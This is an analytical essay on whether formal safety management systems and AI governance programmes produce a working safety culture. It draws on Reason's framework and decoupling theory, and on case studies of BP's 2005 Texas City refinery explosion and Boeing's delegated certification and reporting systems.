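# Whether formal AI governance produces a working safety culture

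## Safety culture, management systems and AI governance programmes

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how people in an organisation treat risk, especially when safety requires extra time or money. A management system is the formal set of written policies, roles, procedures, audits and reviews that an organisation uses to control a class of risk. Airlines, refineries and nuclear plants have worked with both for decades. More recently, AI companies have built management systems with safety committees, published rules for testing new models, and channels for staff to raise concerns.

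A company can have every required committee and procedure and still ignore a warning. An engineer may file a report and the right committee may read it on schedule, but the product ships anyway on the date set months earlier. In *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, the safety researcher Patrick Hudson argues that even a thorough management system cannot guarantee lasting safe performance unless the organisation's culture supports it.

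### Reason's five components

The US aviation and space agencies use James Reason's account of safety culture. Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, argued in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) that managers could build such a culture out of practical parts, and he described five. Some scholars dispute that managers can build a safety culture this way.

In a reporting culture, people are willing to report errors, including their own, and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. That depends on a just culture, where staff trust managers not to punish honest mistakes and know which conduct, such as sabotage or reckless rule-breaking, will still be punished. (Reason thought the workforce would find a blanket amnesty neither credible nor fair.) In a flexible culture, control can pass in an emergency from the usual hierarchy to the people on the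 spot who know the task, and return afterwards. In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from its reports and is willing to make major changes when those conclusions require it. Together, these four produce an informed culture, in which the people who run the system have current knowledge of what could make it fail. Reason treated an informed culture as very nearly the same as a safety culture. NASA's *SMA Program Profile* (2014) keeps his other four components but replaces "informed" with "engaged", meaning how far employees take part in the rest.

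Employees see little point in the extra work of writing a report if they doubt that managers will act on it, and fear of reprisals deters them even more. Reason studied two aviation schemes that overcame these problems. In the US scheme, pilots report incidents to NASA, which has no power over their licences, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does. The FAA may still find a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot had a clean record for five years and filed the report within ten days. Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s.

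British Airways told its crews that it would rarely discipline them for incidents they reported, and between 1990 and 1995 the number of safety reports they filed each year more than trebled. Over two of those years, the number of reports the airline classed as severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds. The increase in reports is decent evidence that crews report more when they are protected from discipline. The drop in serious events is harder to interpret, because the airline graded its own reports and Reason gave no comparison airline.

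The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, says in its *Safety Management Manual* (2018) that an organisation that has put in place all the safety management requirements but lacks a positive safety culture "is likely to underperform". It calls culture "arguably the single most important influence" on the management of safety. The word "arguably" is sensible, since investigators often diagnose a poor culture only after an accident, when they already know to look for one. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* describes an example at Boeing, where procedures matched ICAO's framework but staff doubted the reporting system. ICAO also thinks a working management system influences culture, because it makes managers' support for safety visible and involves staff.

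An organisation can acquire a management system much more easily than a safety culture. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) explains this using the work of the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who divided culture into three levels. The first level is what people can see, such as how a company rewards and punishes people. The second is the values the company states in policies and public statements. The deepest is shared assumptions, which people have absorbed from how the organisation handled past difficulties and can seldom put into words. A board can add a committee or a policy quickly, but shared assumptions are the hardest level to change.

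Safety culture is also hard to measure. The National Academies' committee warned that surveys capture culture only at the surface and at one moment. When the FAA's aviation safety office surveyed its employees, 30% responded in 2022 and 37% in 2023, so the results may not represent the majority who did not respond.

### How a management system works

The aviation version is the safety management system (SMS), a standard set of policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. Its core is a cycle whose steps ICAO's manual describes in some detail.

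The work starts when somebody notices a hazard. Staff rate how likely it is to cause harm, from 1 to 5, and how bad the worst foreseeable harm would be, from A (catastrophic) to E (negligible). If they expect it to cause harm occasionally (4) and think it could seriously injure someone (B), the risk is rated 4B. ICAO's example matrix classes this as intolerable, so the organisation must reduce the risk at once or stop the activity. It might cancel the activity, make the harm rarer or milder, or isolate the effects with barriers and backups. Staff then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ICAO's flow chart ends with either taking action and continuing or not performing the operation.

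Managers record the hazard, their assumptions and the chosen control in a register, so that nobody forgets a known problem. Auditors later check whether the control works in practice. If it does not, the organisation reviews the original assessment, corrects the control and repeats the cycle.

The score depends largely on judgement. If the same staff decide that the harm is remote (3) rather than occasional, the score for the same hazard becomes 3B, which ICAO's example table counts as tolerable and which management may choose to accept. A team with a launch date next week has an obvious reason to prefer the lower score, and an auditor who checks only that the hazard has a score and a signature will not see whether the score is justified. The cycle also depends on someone reporting the hazard in the first place, and ICAO observes that people's willingness to report depends largely on the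 benefits and disadvantages they expect from doing so.

The FAA describes a safety management system as a tool for decision-makers, and contrasts it with a traditional safety programme that runs apart from the business. The same contrast is useful for assessing AI companies, because many of their safety structures began as separate teams.

### The parts of an AI governance programme

An AI governance programme is a management system for the risks of developing or using AI. Companies assemble theirs from several parts.

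The part of AI governance most specific to the field is the frontier safety framework, a company's published rules on which tests and safeguards its most capable models need. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for it and what protections must be in place before the company releases a model that passes the threshold for that capability. These steps follow the same hazard cycle, but the hazard is a capability instead of a mechanical fault.

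Two general standards cover a wider range of companies, including those that only use AI. One is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society, choose controls, audit itself, hold management reviews and correct what it finds. The controls listed in its annex include a process for reporting concerns. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against the standard, but the certificate covers the management system, within a scope the organisation defines, and not the safety of any particular model.

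The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance that does not lead to a certificate. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping, measuring and managing correspond roughly to finding, assessing and controlling a hazard. The "govern" function covers responsibilities and policies, and it includes culture as one more item for an organisation to put in place, by fostering a safety-first way of thinking among its staff.

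A board committee consists of directors, who can question executives and, through the full board, replace the chief executive. In a release review, the company assembles the evidence and decides whether to release a model. An internal safety committee usually consists of senior staff who read the test results and either rule on the release or advise the person who does. If the committee only advises, it cannot stop a chief executive who disagrees. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI development with past industrial disasters and lists a safety review without a veto among the signs that commercial incentives have overridden other concerns.

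The last part is internal reporting channels, which are hotlines, forms or offices through which staff can raise concerns outside their line of management. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a good reason for having them: senior managers make the major decisions on risk, but people several levels below them create the risks and see them first. Staff at an AI developer may also stumble on a new danger during work unrelated to safety. The framework calls for a culture in which staff can speak up without fear of retaliation, such as dismissal, lower pay, a poor review or exclusion. Some channels are anonymous, so nobody knows who made the report, and others are confidential, so only a designated person does. Anonymity protects the reporter better, but investigators cannot go back to the reporter with questions. ICAO treats a shift from anonymous towards confidential reports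 as a sign that trust is growing.

A company's published framework may leave it unclear who makes decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 25% for reporting on its governance structure. The framework described three stages (plan; evaluate and mitigate; decide) but gave too little detail on which bodies were involved. The grade covers only the published text, so the company may run its reviews better than the framework describes, or much worse. It may also have revised the text since December 2025.

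### Following a warning to a decision

One way to test whether a programme works, at a refinery or an AI company, is to follow a single warning through it. Somebody has to report the concern, it has to reach a person with the authority to act on it (escalation), and it has to change the decision. How the organisation then treats the person who reported it also matters, because colleagues will notice before they report anything themselves.

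Kroll and colleagues studied accidents and reached a similar list of what dissent needs: protected channels, standing, and a real capacity to affect decisions. They point out that permission to raise a concern does not prevent the outcome it warns of unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive. In their account of Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, then responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which set off the run that destroyed it.

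In an invented example, a warning has a 70% chance of getting through each of the three steps, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The table also shows the same company after it adds a hotline that raises reporting to 95% and changes nothing else, and a company whose decision-makers act on only 10% of the warnings that reach them.

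| Invented company | Concern reported | Reaches someone with authority | Changes the decision | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers usually act | 70% | 70% | 70% | 34% |
| The same, with a hotline | 95% | 70% | 70% | 47% |
| Decision-makers rarely act | 70% | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| The same, with a hotline | 95% | 70% | 10% | 7% |

The hotline raises the total by the same proportion in both companies, a little over a third. In the company whose managers rarely act, that is about two more warnings in every hundred. If that company instead persuaded its managers to act on 20% of warnings rather than 10%, without changing reporting, the total would rise from 5% to about 10%.

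Real steps depend on each other, mostly in ways that make things worse. Reason's sceptical employee asks whether a report is worth writing when no good is likely to come of it. If a company's managers act on one warning in ten, staff will learn this, and a hotline will probably never bring reporting close to 95%.

Some warnings are also harder to pass on at every stage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all warnings are easy to act on and have a 90% chance of getting through each step, while the other half would delay a product and have a 50% chance. The average at each step is still 70%, and the overall share that changes a decision is higher than before, at 43%. But the warnings that would delay a product get through only one time in eight. A company could therefore publish respectable figures on how it handles concerns while failing to act on most of these warnings.

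How reporters are treated then affects the first step. Reason quotes Sheryl Chappell of NASA and Mike O'Leary of British Airways, who were closely involved in the two aviation schemes, as saying that trust is fragile and that disciplining even one person who reported could stop the flow of useful reports. Staff can also stay silent for reasons other than punishment. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a workshop at which Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School added the fear of seeming incompetent or negative as another reason. Staff may also stop noticing that there is anything to report once they have got used to a departure from safe limits that has so far done no harm (sociologists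 call this normalisation of deviance).

Some warnings are mistaken, and an organisation that acted on every one would be badly run. When managers overrule a concern, the useful evidence about safety culture is whether someone with authority examined the concern on its merits and gave the person who raised it reasons they could respond to.

### Symbolic compliance

A company may have an impressive set of committees and still regularly disregard warnings when it makes decisions. Symbolic compliance means having the required documents and committees without letting them affect decisions. The idea comes from the sociology of organisations, particularly from the Stanford researchers John Meyer and Brian Rowan.

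In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) set out to explain why organisations build formal structures that have little to do with their daily work. They argued that many of these structures spread because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as the mark of a proper organisation, rather than because they coordinate work efficiently, as the usual theory held. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they work. Meyer and Rowan gave safety as an example. Organisations took on safety programmes and professionals as laws, unions and professions became concerned with safety.

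Formal structures can conflict with getting the work done, and close inspection would expose the conflict. Organisations therefore keep the structures but let the work proceed separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Goals become vague, inspection becomes ceremonial, and data on results are neglected. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they wrote, and hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. This need not be fraud. People inside and outside the organisation assume everyone is acting in good faith, and many of them are. Outsiders also have their own reasons not to look too closely. The sociologist of law Lauren Edelman (2016) later traced a version of this in American civil rights law, where courts came to defer to employers' symbolic compliance.

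Meyer and Rowan's paper is theoretical and takes its examples mostly from schools and hospitals, so it cannot show how common decoupling is in safety work, but it does suggest where to expect it. They thought the pressure was strongest where outsiders find the output hard to judge, and gave research and development units as one example. Safety work at an AI company seems to fit, because nobody can observe the accidents it prevents.

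Researchers have since applied the idea to AI companies. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, connects decoupling with "ethics washing", in which a company promotes an image of responsible conduct to benefit its reputation. It also describes how decoupling can happen less deliberately, when several teams share responsibility without clearly defined roles and accountability is lost.

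Reason's *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) describes a much older case of appearance taking priority over function. Between the 1860s and the 1880s, Britain was not at war with any major power, and a gleaming ship was the main way to win promotion in the Royal Navy. Crews took the armoured watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept water out. An inspector who checked only that the doors were present and looked well kept would have missed the fault.

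*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of ethics staff in technology companies, distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In the first, daily practice has little to do with the written policy, as when a company promises a safety review but ships before the review is complete. Tracing a warning through to the final decision will usually expose this. In the second, the company follows the policy, but the policy is only loosely connected to its intended result. For example, a company might complete a release review before every launch, with managers who would act on any bad result, but rely on tests that cannot detect the danger. A warning from someone who distrusts the tests may then be the only sign of a problem.

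## Texas City refinery: bonuses and budgets that worked against safety controls

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 contract workers and injured another 180 people. The refinery had written start-up procedures, alarms, hazard studies, regular audits and a formal review that was supposed to stop a unit from starting in an unsafe condition. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, describes what had become of these controls by that morning and how much BP's managers knew about it.

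### The start-up

The accident began in a 170-foot distillation tower that operators were restarting after a month of maintenance. Normally, operators pump liquid hydrocarbons into the tower and heat them. The lighter part leaves the top as vapour and the heavier part leaves the bottom as liquid. If the bottom valve stays shut while liquid goes in, the tower fills up.

For two years the refinery had carried out a safety review before restarting units after maintenance. In each review, a technical team checked the alarms and instruments, and senior managers had to confirm that everyone who was not needed had left the area. The coordinator in charge of this part of the refinery did not know that the review applied to the tower, so nobody did one.

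Operators had reported that the instrument measuring the liquid level needed repair. Supervisors decided the maintenance schedule left too little time for the repair and postponed it until after the start-up. The sight glass, through which someone could have checked the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for several years. On March 22 technicians began testing the alarms, but a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting, then initialled the form to say the checks were complete.

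The night crew began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The level instrument covered only the bottom nine feet. One alarm sounded at 7.6 feet, but a second, independent alarm at 7.9 feet had worn parts and did not sound. The operator carried on until the instrument read 99%, although the written procedure called for 50%. Operators at Texas City normally filled the tower too high because they had learned that the level tended to drop during a start-up, which could damage equipment. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the level had gone above the instrument's range. BP had software for alerting managers to departures from safe limits, but had set no upper limit for the level in this tower and had never activated the reporting feature.

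The day shift found only one vague line in the control room's log about the filling. After a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, the operator at the controls kept the bottom valve shut when pumping resumed at 9:51. The only supervisor experienced with the unit left an hour later for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. For three hours they pumped liquid in and let none out. Shortly after 1 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control room screen showed 7.9 feet and falling, probably because the instrument was not calibrated for the liquid's density.

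Ten minutes later the liquid spilled over the top of the tower and ran down a pipe to the relief valves, which released it into a 1950s drum and stack. The stack was open to the air, whereas a safer system would have contained the liquid and burned the vapour in a flare. The liquid shot out of the top and evaporated as it fell, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour cloud. All 15 people killed were in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum because it was convenient for contractors working on a neighbouring unit.

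These controls were often in worse shape than their paperwork. In one safety review, staff dismissed a tower overfill as not credible because the tower had a level instrument and an alarm. But BP never put either device on its list of critical instruments, and investigators found no record of any work on the level instrument in the previous five years.

### Why the injury rate looked good

Refineries distinguish between personal safety, which means preventing slips, falls and similar injuries, and process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and releases of dangerous materials. Seat-belt rules and protective clothing help with personal safety. Process safety depends on measures such as inspecting pipes, testing alarms and designing equipment so that an operator's mistake does not cause a disaster.

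BP judged Texas City mainly by its recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers. At a site with about 1,800 employees, a rate of one would mean 18 cases a year, and a campaign against falls could reduce that fairly quickly. A broken alarm would not affect the rate until its failure contributed to an injury.

In July 2004 the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining and marketing that they had achieved their "best ever" injury rate. Meanwhile, leaks and other escapes of material from pipes and vessels rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004. BP's refining executives considered intervening further but decided against it because the injury rate had improved, according to their vice-president for health and safety.

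The choice of measure also affected where safety effort went. In 2004 managers expanded a programme in which staff watched each other work and commented on unsafe behaviour. It produced 48,000 observations that year, few of which concerned equipment or management decisions.

Three senior BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, had warned in a 2004 article that traditional measures such as days away from work gave no good indication of process safety. The article drew lessons from three incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), could also overlook process safety risks because it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

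### Budgets and bonuses

Much of the refinery's decline predated BP. Amoco owned Texas City until the two companies merged, and capital spending there fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000. In 1999 BP's chief executive told the merged company's business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001, and the head of refining and marketing presented this to refinery leaders as a directive. Texas City cut about 23% in the first year. The savings included cuts to maintenance and inspection staff, fire drills and the central training organisation, and the training department shrank from 28 people to eight by 2004.

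In late 2004 executives asked for another 25% cut to the following year's budget. The refinery's leader argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored.

The bonus plan weighted cost at 50% and safety at 10%, and executives in London approved the payouts. In 2003 and 2004 its only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which also gave staff a reason not to report injuries. If payouts rose in proportion to results, a 20% improvement on cost was worth as much as the entire safety component. Managers also had individual performance contracts, in which health, safety and the environment together usually counted for less than 20% and process safety did not appear.

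The best evidence that the bonus formula affected behaviour is that the refinery completed fewer process safety tasks on time after BP removed that measure from the formula. Until 2003, the formula included the share of these tasks, such as fixing problems found in an audit, that were completed on time. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%, and the process safety manager pointed out that the fall had followed the change. The timing is consistent with the bonus having an effect, but two years at one refinery cannot separate that effect from the effect of tight budgets.

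### Who received the warnings

The refinery had plenty of warning that the stack was dangerous. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board documented eight serious releases from it between 1994 and 2004, six of which formed a vapour cloud at or near the ground. In one, operators had overfilled another tower because of a faulty level reading. Staff recorded five of the eight as environmental releases and left the other three out of the company's databases. They investigated only two as safety incidents.

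Amoco's planners had proposed getting rid of such stacks in 1991. OSHA cited a similar stack at the refinery as unsafe in 1992, then withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 2002 engineers designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough to serve this unit as well. A smaller pipe would save $150,000, and the refinery manager told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases".

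More general warnings came from studies and audits, most of which reached people who could have acted on them.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Study raising "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" | Site director and London executives | Site managers proposed a $150 million programme, mainly for tanks, docks and utilities rather than the units that process oil |
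| September 2003 | Audit finding equipment in poor condition and budgets too small for known risks | Site director | Included measures in the 2005 budget, more than a year later |
| March 2004 | Internal audit finding widespread tolerance of broken safety rules across 35 BP businesses | Head of refining and marketing | Told businesses to review vehicle safety and the control of hazardous jobs |
| August 2004 | Presentation showing that Texas City accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year | Refinery managers | Added the completion of process safety tasks to the site's goals in early 2005 |
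| January 2005 | Workforce survey finding that production pressure and poor equipment endangered staff | Refinery leaders, then senior refining executives in February | Refinery leaders accepted the findings and asked for $41 million more in the 2006 budget |

The refinery's leader had commissioned the 2005 survey because he wanted the "brutal facts". Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 people, and reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The consultants also noted that managers might put off maintenance because they were judged immediately on injuries and budgets, while the consequences of neglected equipment might not appear until someone else had their job.

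On March 17, six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader summarised the survey for his supervisors. He accepted responsibility for the results. He also told them that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever", that the refinery had made over $1 billion in profit in 2004, and that their efforts on safety had persuaded a senior executive to raise everyone's bonus.

Some bad news was left out as reports moved up the company. The annual safety report that BP's chief executive received for 2004 described "real advancements" in refining and marketing and did not mention the three deaths at Texas City. Staff also left some incidents unreported because they feared the consequences, a risk listed in the refinery's own safety plan for 2005. But an anonymous hotline would have done little about the main problem, since the refinery's managers and several executives above them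 had already heard that its equipment was dangerous. They responded by making smaller budget cuts and enforcing rules on workers more strictly.

### The Baker Panel's survey of five refineries

In August 2005 the Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review of its safety culture. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker and known as the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's US refineries. BP paid for the review, though the board's chairman called it thorough and independent (*Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*).

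The panel could find no existing survey that dealt specifically with process safety, so it wrote one. In May 2006 employees and contractors responded anonymously to 65 statements on matters such as whether workers bothered to report minor incidents and near misses. Of 10,298 people, 7,451 (72%) took part. The response rate was lowest at the Whiting refinery in Indiana (65%) and highest at Texas City (76%). The panel analysed the answers by job to compare managers with operators and maintenance technicians, and withheld results for any group of fewer than 15.

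Workforce surveys often treat 60% positive answers as a good result. The panel thought that was too lenient for questions about explosion risk. It wanted managers to look more closely at any statement that about 20% of people answered negatively, and to give particular attention to any with more than 25% negative answers.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel drew on the survey, interviews and site visits. It found a very open and trusting environment at Cherry Point in Washington state and a generally good one at Carson in California. It also found that managers at Texas City, Whiting and Toledo, Ohio, had not established trust or effective communication with the workforce. All five refineries had the same corporate management system, so the system cannot explain the differences. Local managers and the habits each refinery inherited from its previous owners probably mattered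 a good deal.

The survey is limited as evidence about the explosion because it took place 14 months afterwards, when staff at Texas City had good reason to think differently about safety. Also, nobody had asked workers at another company the same questions. The Telos survey is a better guide to what people at Texas City believed before the explosion.

### Did the cost cuts matter, or do they only look that way afterwards?

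After an explosion at any large refinery, investigators who search its files will find alarming memos and rejected requests for money. Refineries that have not exploded probably have similar files, but nobody examines them. The Baker Panel acknowledged that it could not say whether BP was better or worse than other companies, and it lacked enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety.

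Some of the figures favour BP. Texas City's maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003–2004, though much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. According to the benchmarking firm whose data BP used, the refinery spent more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity. Several of the failures on the day would also have cost very little to prevent, for example by cleaning a sight glass or parking trailers elsewhere.

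The refinery's safety plan of March 15, 2005, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". That prediction is weaker than it looks, because Texas City had suffered 23 deaths in the previous 30 years, or about three every four years. Its managers could have made much the same forecast at almost any time.

Other evidence is harder to attribute to hindsight. In 1999 the leader of one BP refinery judged the 25% cut unsafe after years of earlier cuts, and refused to carry it out in full. In October 2002 BP's own analysts concluded that Texas City's poor condition was "clearly linked" to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. That same month the executive in charge of refining told the business units that their finances were in "crisis mode", and the manager of the part of the refinery that later exploded ordered more cuts, including a halt to new training courses.

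Most of the steps from one budget cut to the explosion can also be traced. In 2002 a project team considered connecting the drum to a flare. It rejected the idea because nobody had completed an up-to-date study of the unit's relief valves. The team learned that budget cuts had delayed that study by at least a year. The old drum and stack were still in use at the time of the explosion in March 2005. A flare system large enough to hold the liquid would probably have prevented the cloud from forming.

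Cost cutting therefore made a serious accident at Texas City more likely, and BP's own staff had told the company so. It is impossible to know whether this tower would have overfilled in a better-funded refinery, and tight schedules contributed to the failures that day at least as directly as tight budgets.

### What BP changed

OSHA found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million, then the largest penalty in the agency's history. In 2009 OSHA proposed another $87 million in fines, mostly for hazards at Texas City that BP had agreed to correct but had not. BP moved many of the refinery's staff to an off-site building, banned occupied trailers from areas where an explosion could reach them, and promised to remove every open stack handling flammable material at its US refineries.

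In its final report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. The Baker Panel recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board on the company's progress for at least five years. Both also called for new leading and lagging indicators of process safety. Leading indicators show whether controls are being maintained, for example the share of equipment inspections finished on time, while lagging indicators count failures such as leaks. By the time the panel published its report, BP had begun tracking several such indicators at corporate level, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute issued a standard set for the industry.

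In April of that year, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. The Chemical Safety Board later found that neither company had effectively applied Texas City's lessons about process safety indicators to offshore drilling.

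In 2022, a fire killed two more workers at the Toledo refinery, one of the three where the Baker Panel had found poor trust between managers and staff. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report on that fire referred back to Texas City, according to the agency's *Investigation Digest* (2025).

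## Boeing: a safety management system that employees did not trust

Government inspectors cited BP's refinery at Texas City, but in American aircraft manufacturing, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the regulator's work. More than 1,000 people at Boeing approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on behalf of the FAA. Boeing pays their salaries, and an employee who refuses an approval may delay one of its deliveries.

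### Delegated certification

US law has allowed the aviation regulator to delegate some of its work since the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA widened the scheme so that a company with the right expertise could apply for an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and Boeing received its first in 2009. The FAA calls the employees who do the delegated work unit members. A unit member acting for the FAA is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. The FAA's expert panel on Boeing explained in February 2024 that the company must give unit members enough authority and prevent other duties or other managers from interfering.

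The FAA delegates partly to reduce its own workload. Final assembly alone involves more than 2,400 manufacturing processes for the 737 and 4,400 for the 787, according to *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department.

Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft without the last approval, the airworthiness certificate. FAA managers told the auditors that unit members were most likely to face pressure at the final inspection for this certificate. While unit members issued the certificates, Boeing could present an aircraft for inspection at any time, which could leave them too little time before the delivery date. When FAA inspectors took over, they made Boeing schedule inspections in advance, which removed one source of pressure without requiring anyone's attitude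 to change.

### A pledge in 2015 and two crashes

In 2009 the FAA asked manufacturers what they thought of a rule requiring safety management systems. According to the FAA's expert panel, Boeing replied that it embraced the principles but expected little benefit to its own safety and compliance. It was mainly concerned that a rule might disrupt effective systems it already had.

Six years later Boeing promised to adopt a safety management system throughout its commercial aircraft business. The promise formed part of a settlement of 13 FAA investigations into alleged quality and certification lapses. The FAA accepted the system in December 2020 and Boeing put it into operation in June 2021, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the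 United States.)

After Boeing promised a safety management system, but before it had a working one, two nearly new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators blamed new flight software that could push the aircraft's nose down. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about this software and that, as a result, American manuals and training materials did not describe it. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him. According to Fortune (2024), critics in Congress also said that Boeing's managers had put undue pressure on employees to approve work done for the FAA.

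Pressure and withheld information need different remedies. A unit member under pressure knows about a problem and needs protection to object to it. That protection doesn't help a reviewer who never receives the relevant facts, because the reviewer doesn't know there is a problem to object to.

Boeing made many changes to its safety management after the crashes. In 2019 its board created a permanent safety committee, the company launched an internal reporting portal called Speak Up, and all engineers began reporting up to the chief engineer. In 2020 the board gave itself the power to take back bonuses from executives responsible for certain safety violations. In 2021 Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and separated the administration of the delegation unit from the design engineers and business units. In 2022 it added an ombudsperson to advise unit members. In November 2019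 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in February 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production quality problems.

### What the expert panel found

Congress ordered an outside review in 2020, and the FAA chose the panel, which included two NASA specialists in human factors and safety culture and several FAA employees. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys run by Boeing and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees from line workers to a director. The review covered Boeing's commercial aircraft, so it left out the Starliner spacecraft that Boeing builds for NASA. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

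Boeing's procedures matched the frameworks of ICAO and the FAA, but the panel thought that they focused on compliance and that an average employee could not tell from the documents what to do. Boeing also kept changing the documents, and it described the revisions in a new version of the main manual only as "Major Rewrite". In interviews and union surveys, many employees showed no knowledge of the system's purpose or procedures. Boeing tracked how many people had completed the training but not whether they had become competent.

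The panel also found that Boeing had developed only part of the system. It had concentrated on assessing risks and, to some extent, on policy, and had done less to check whether its controls worked. Boeing kept its older safety processes running alongside the new system because it had decided that the new system should not disrupt them. It had detailed procedures for assessing decisions about products but none for identifying which business decisions affected safety, so it might never put a cut to a training budget, for example, through the system.

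Employees in every type of job doubted the programme would last, which is more worrying than their not knowing the vocabulary. People who expect a safety initiative to disappear have little reason to take a personal risk for it. Not knowing the vocabulary is fairly weak evidence of a poor safety culture, because a mechanic may report every fault promptly without being able to define a "just culture". The panel accepted that employees could play their part without using the terms.

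#### Speak Up and the preference for managers

Boeing designed its Speak Up portal as a central place for employees to report concerns confidentially, and Boeing's safety documents named it as a preferred way to report. But employees did not trust that it was anonymous. They were also unsure which of Boeing's several reporting systems to use, and preferred to tell their manager instead. Those who filed a report did not always learn the outcome.

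Employees took most of their concerns to managers, which can work well and may be quicker. But the FAA's panel could not confirm that anyone recorded and resolved these concerns systematically, and managers did not consistently enter them into the safety management system. The system therefore probably missed much of what employees knew.

The panel found that the way Boeing investigated safety reports gave employees an obvious reason for distrust. Managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline might also have to investigate reports, including those from their own part of the organisation, so some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation. The panel asked Boeing to make investigations more independent and to tell people the outcome of their reports. It also recommended extending to every site a confidential, non-punitive programme that Boeing, the machinists' union and the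 FAA already ran in Washington state.

#### Pay and furlough ranking

The panel found that Boeing's restructuring of the delegation unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. It also found that Boeing was effectively communicating to staff that unit members were independent, and had provided enough facilities and support staff for the delegated work.

But opportunities for retaliation remained, particularly through salary and furlough ranking, which affects who has to stop work first when the company cuts back. The supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career could also take part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. Such retaliation is hard to prove because a slightly lower rating looks much like an ordinary management judgement. Some unit members told the panel that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently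 or changed their assignments without being asked. The panel reported these accounts without ruling on individual cases.

The panel also said that some of the restructuring had happened only "on paper". Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. When the panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its protections worked, Boeing supplied none.

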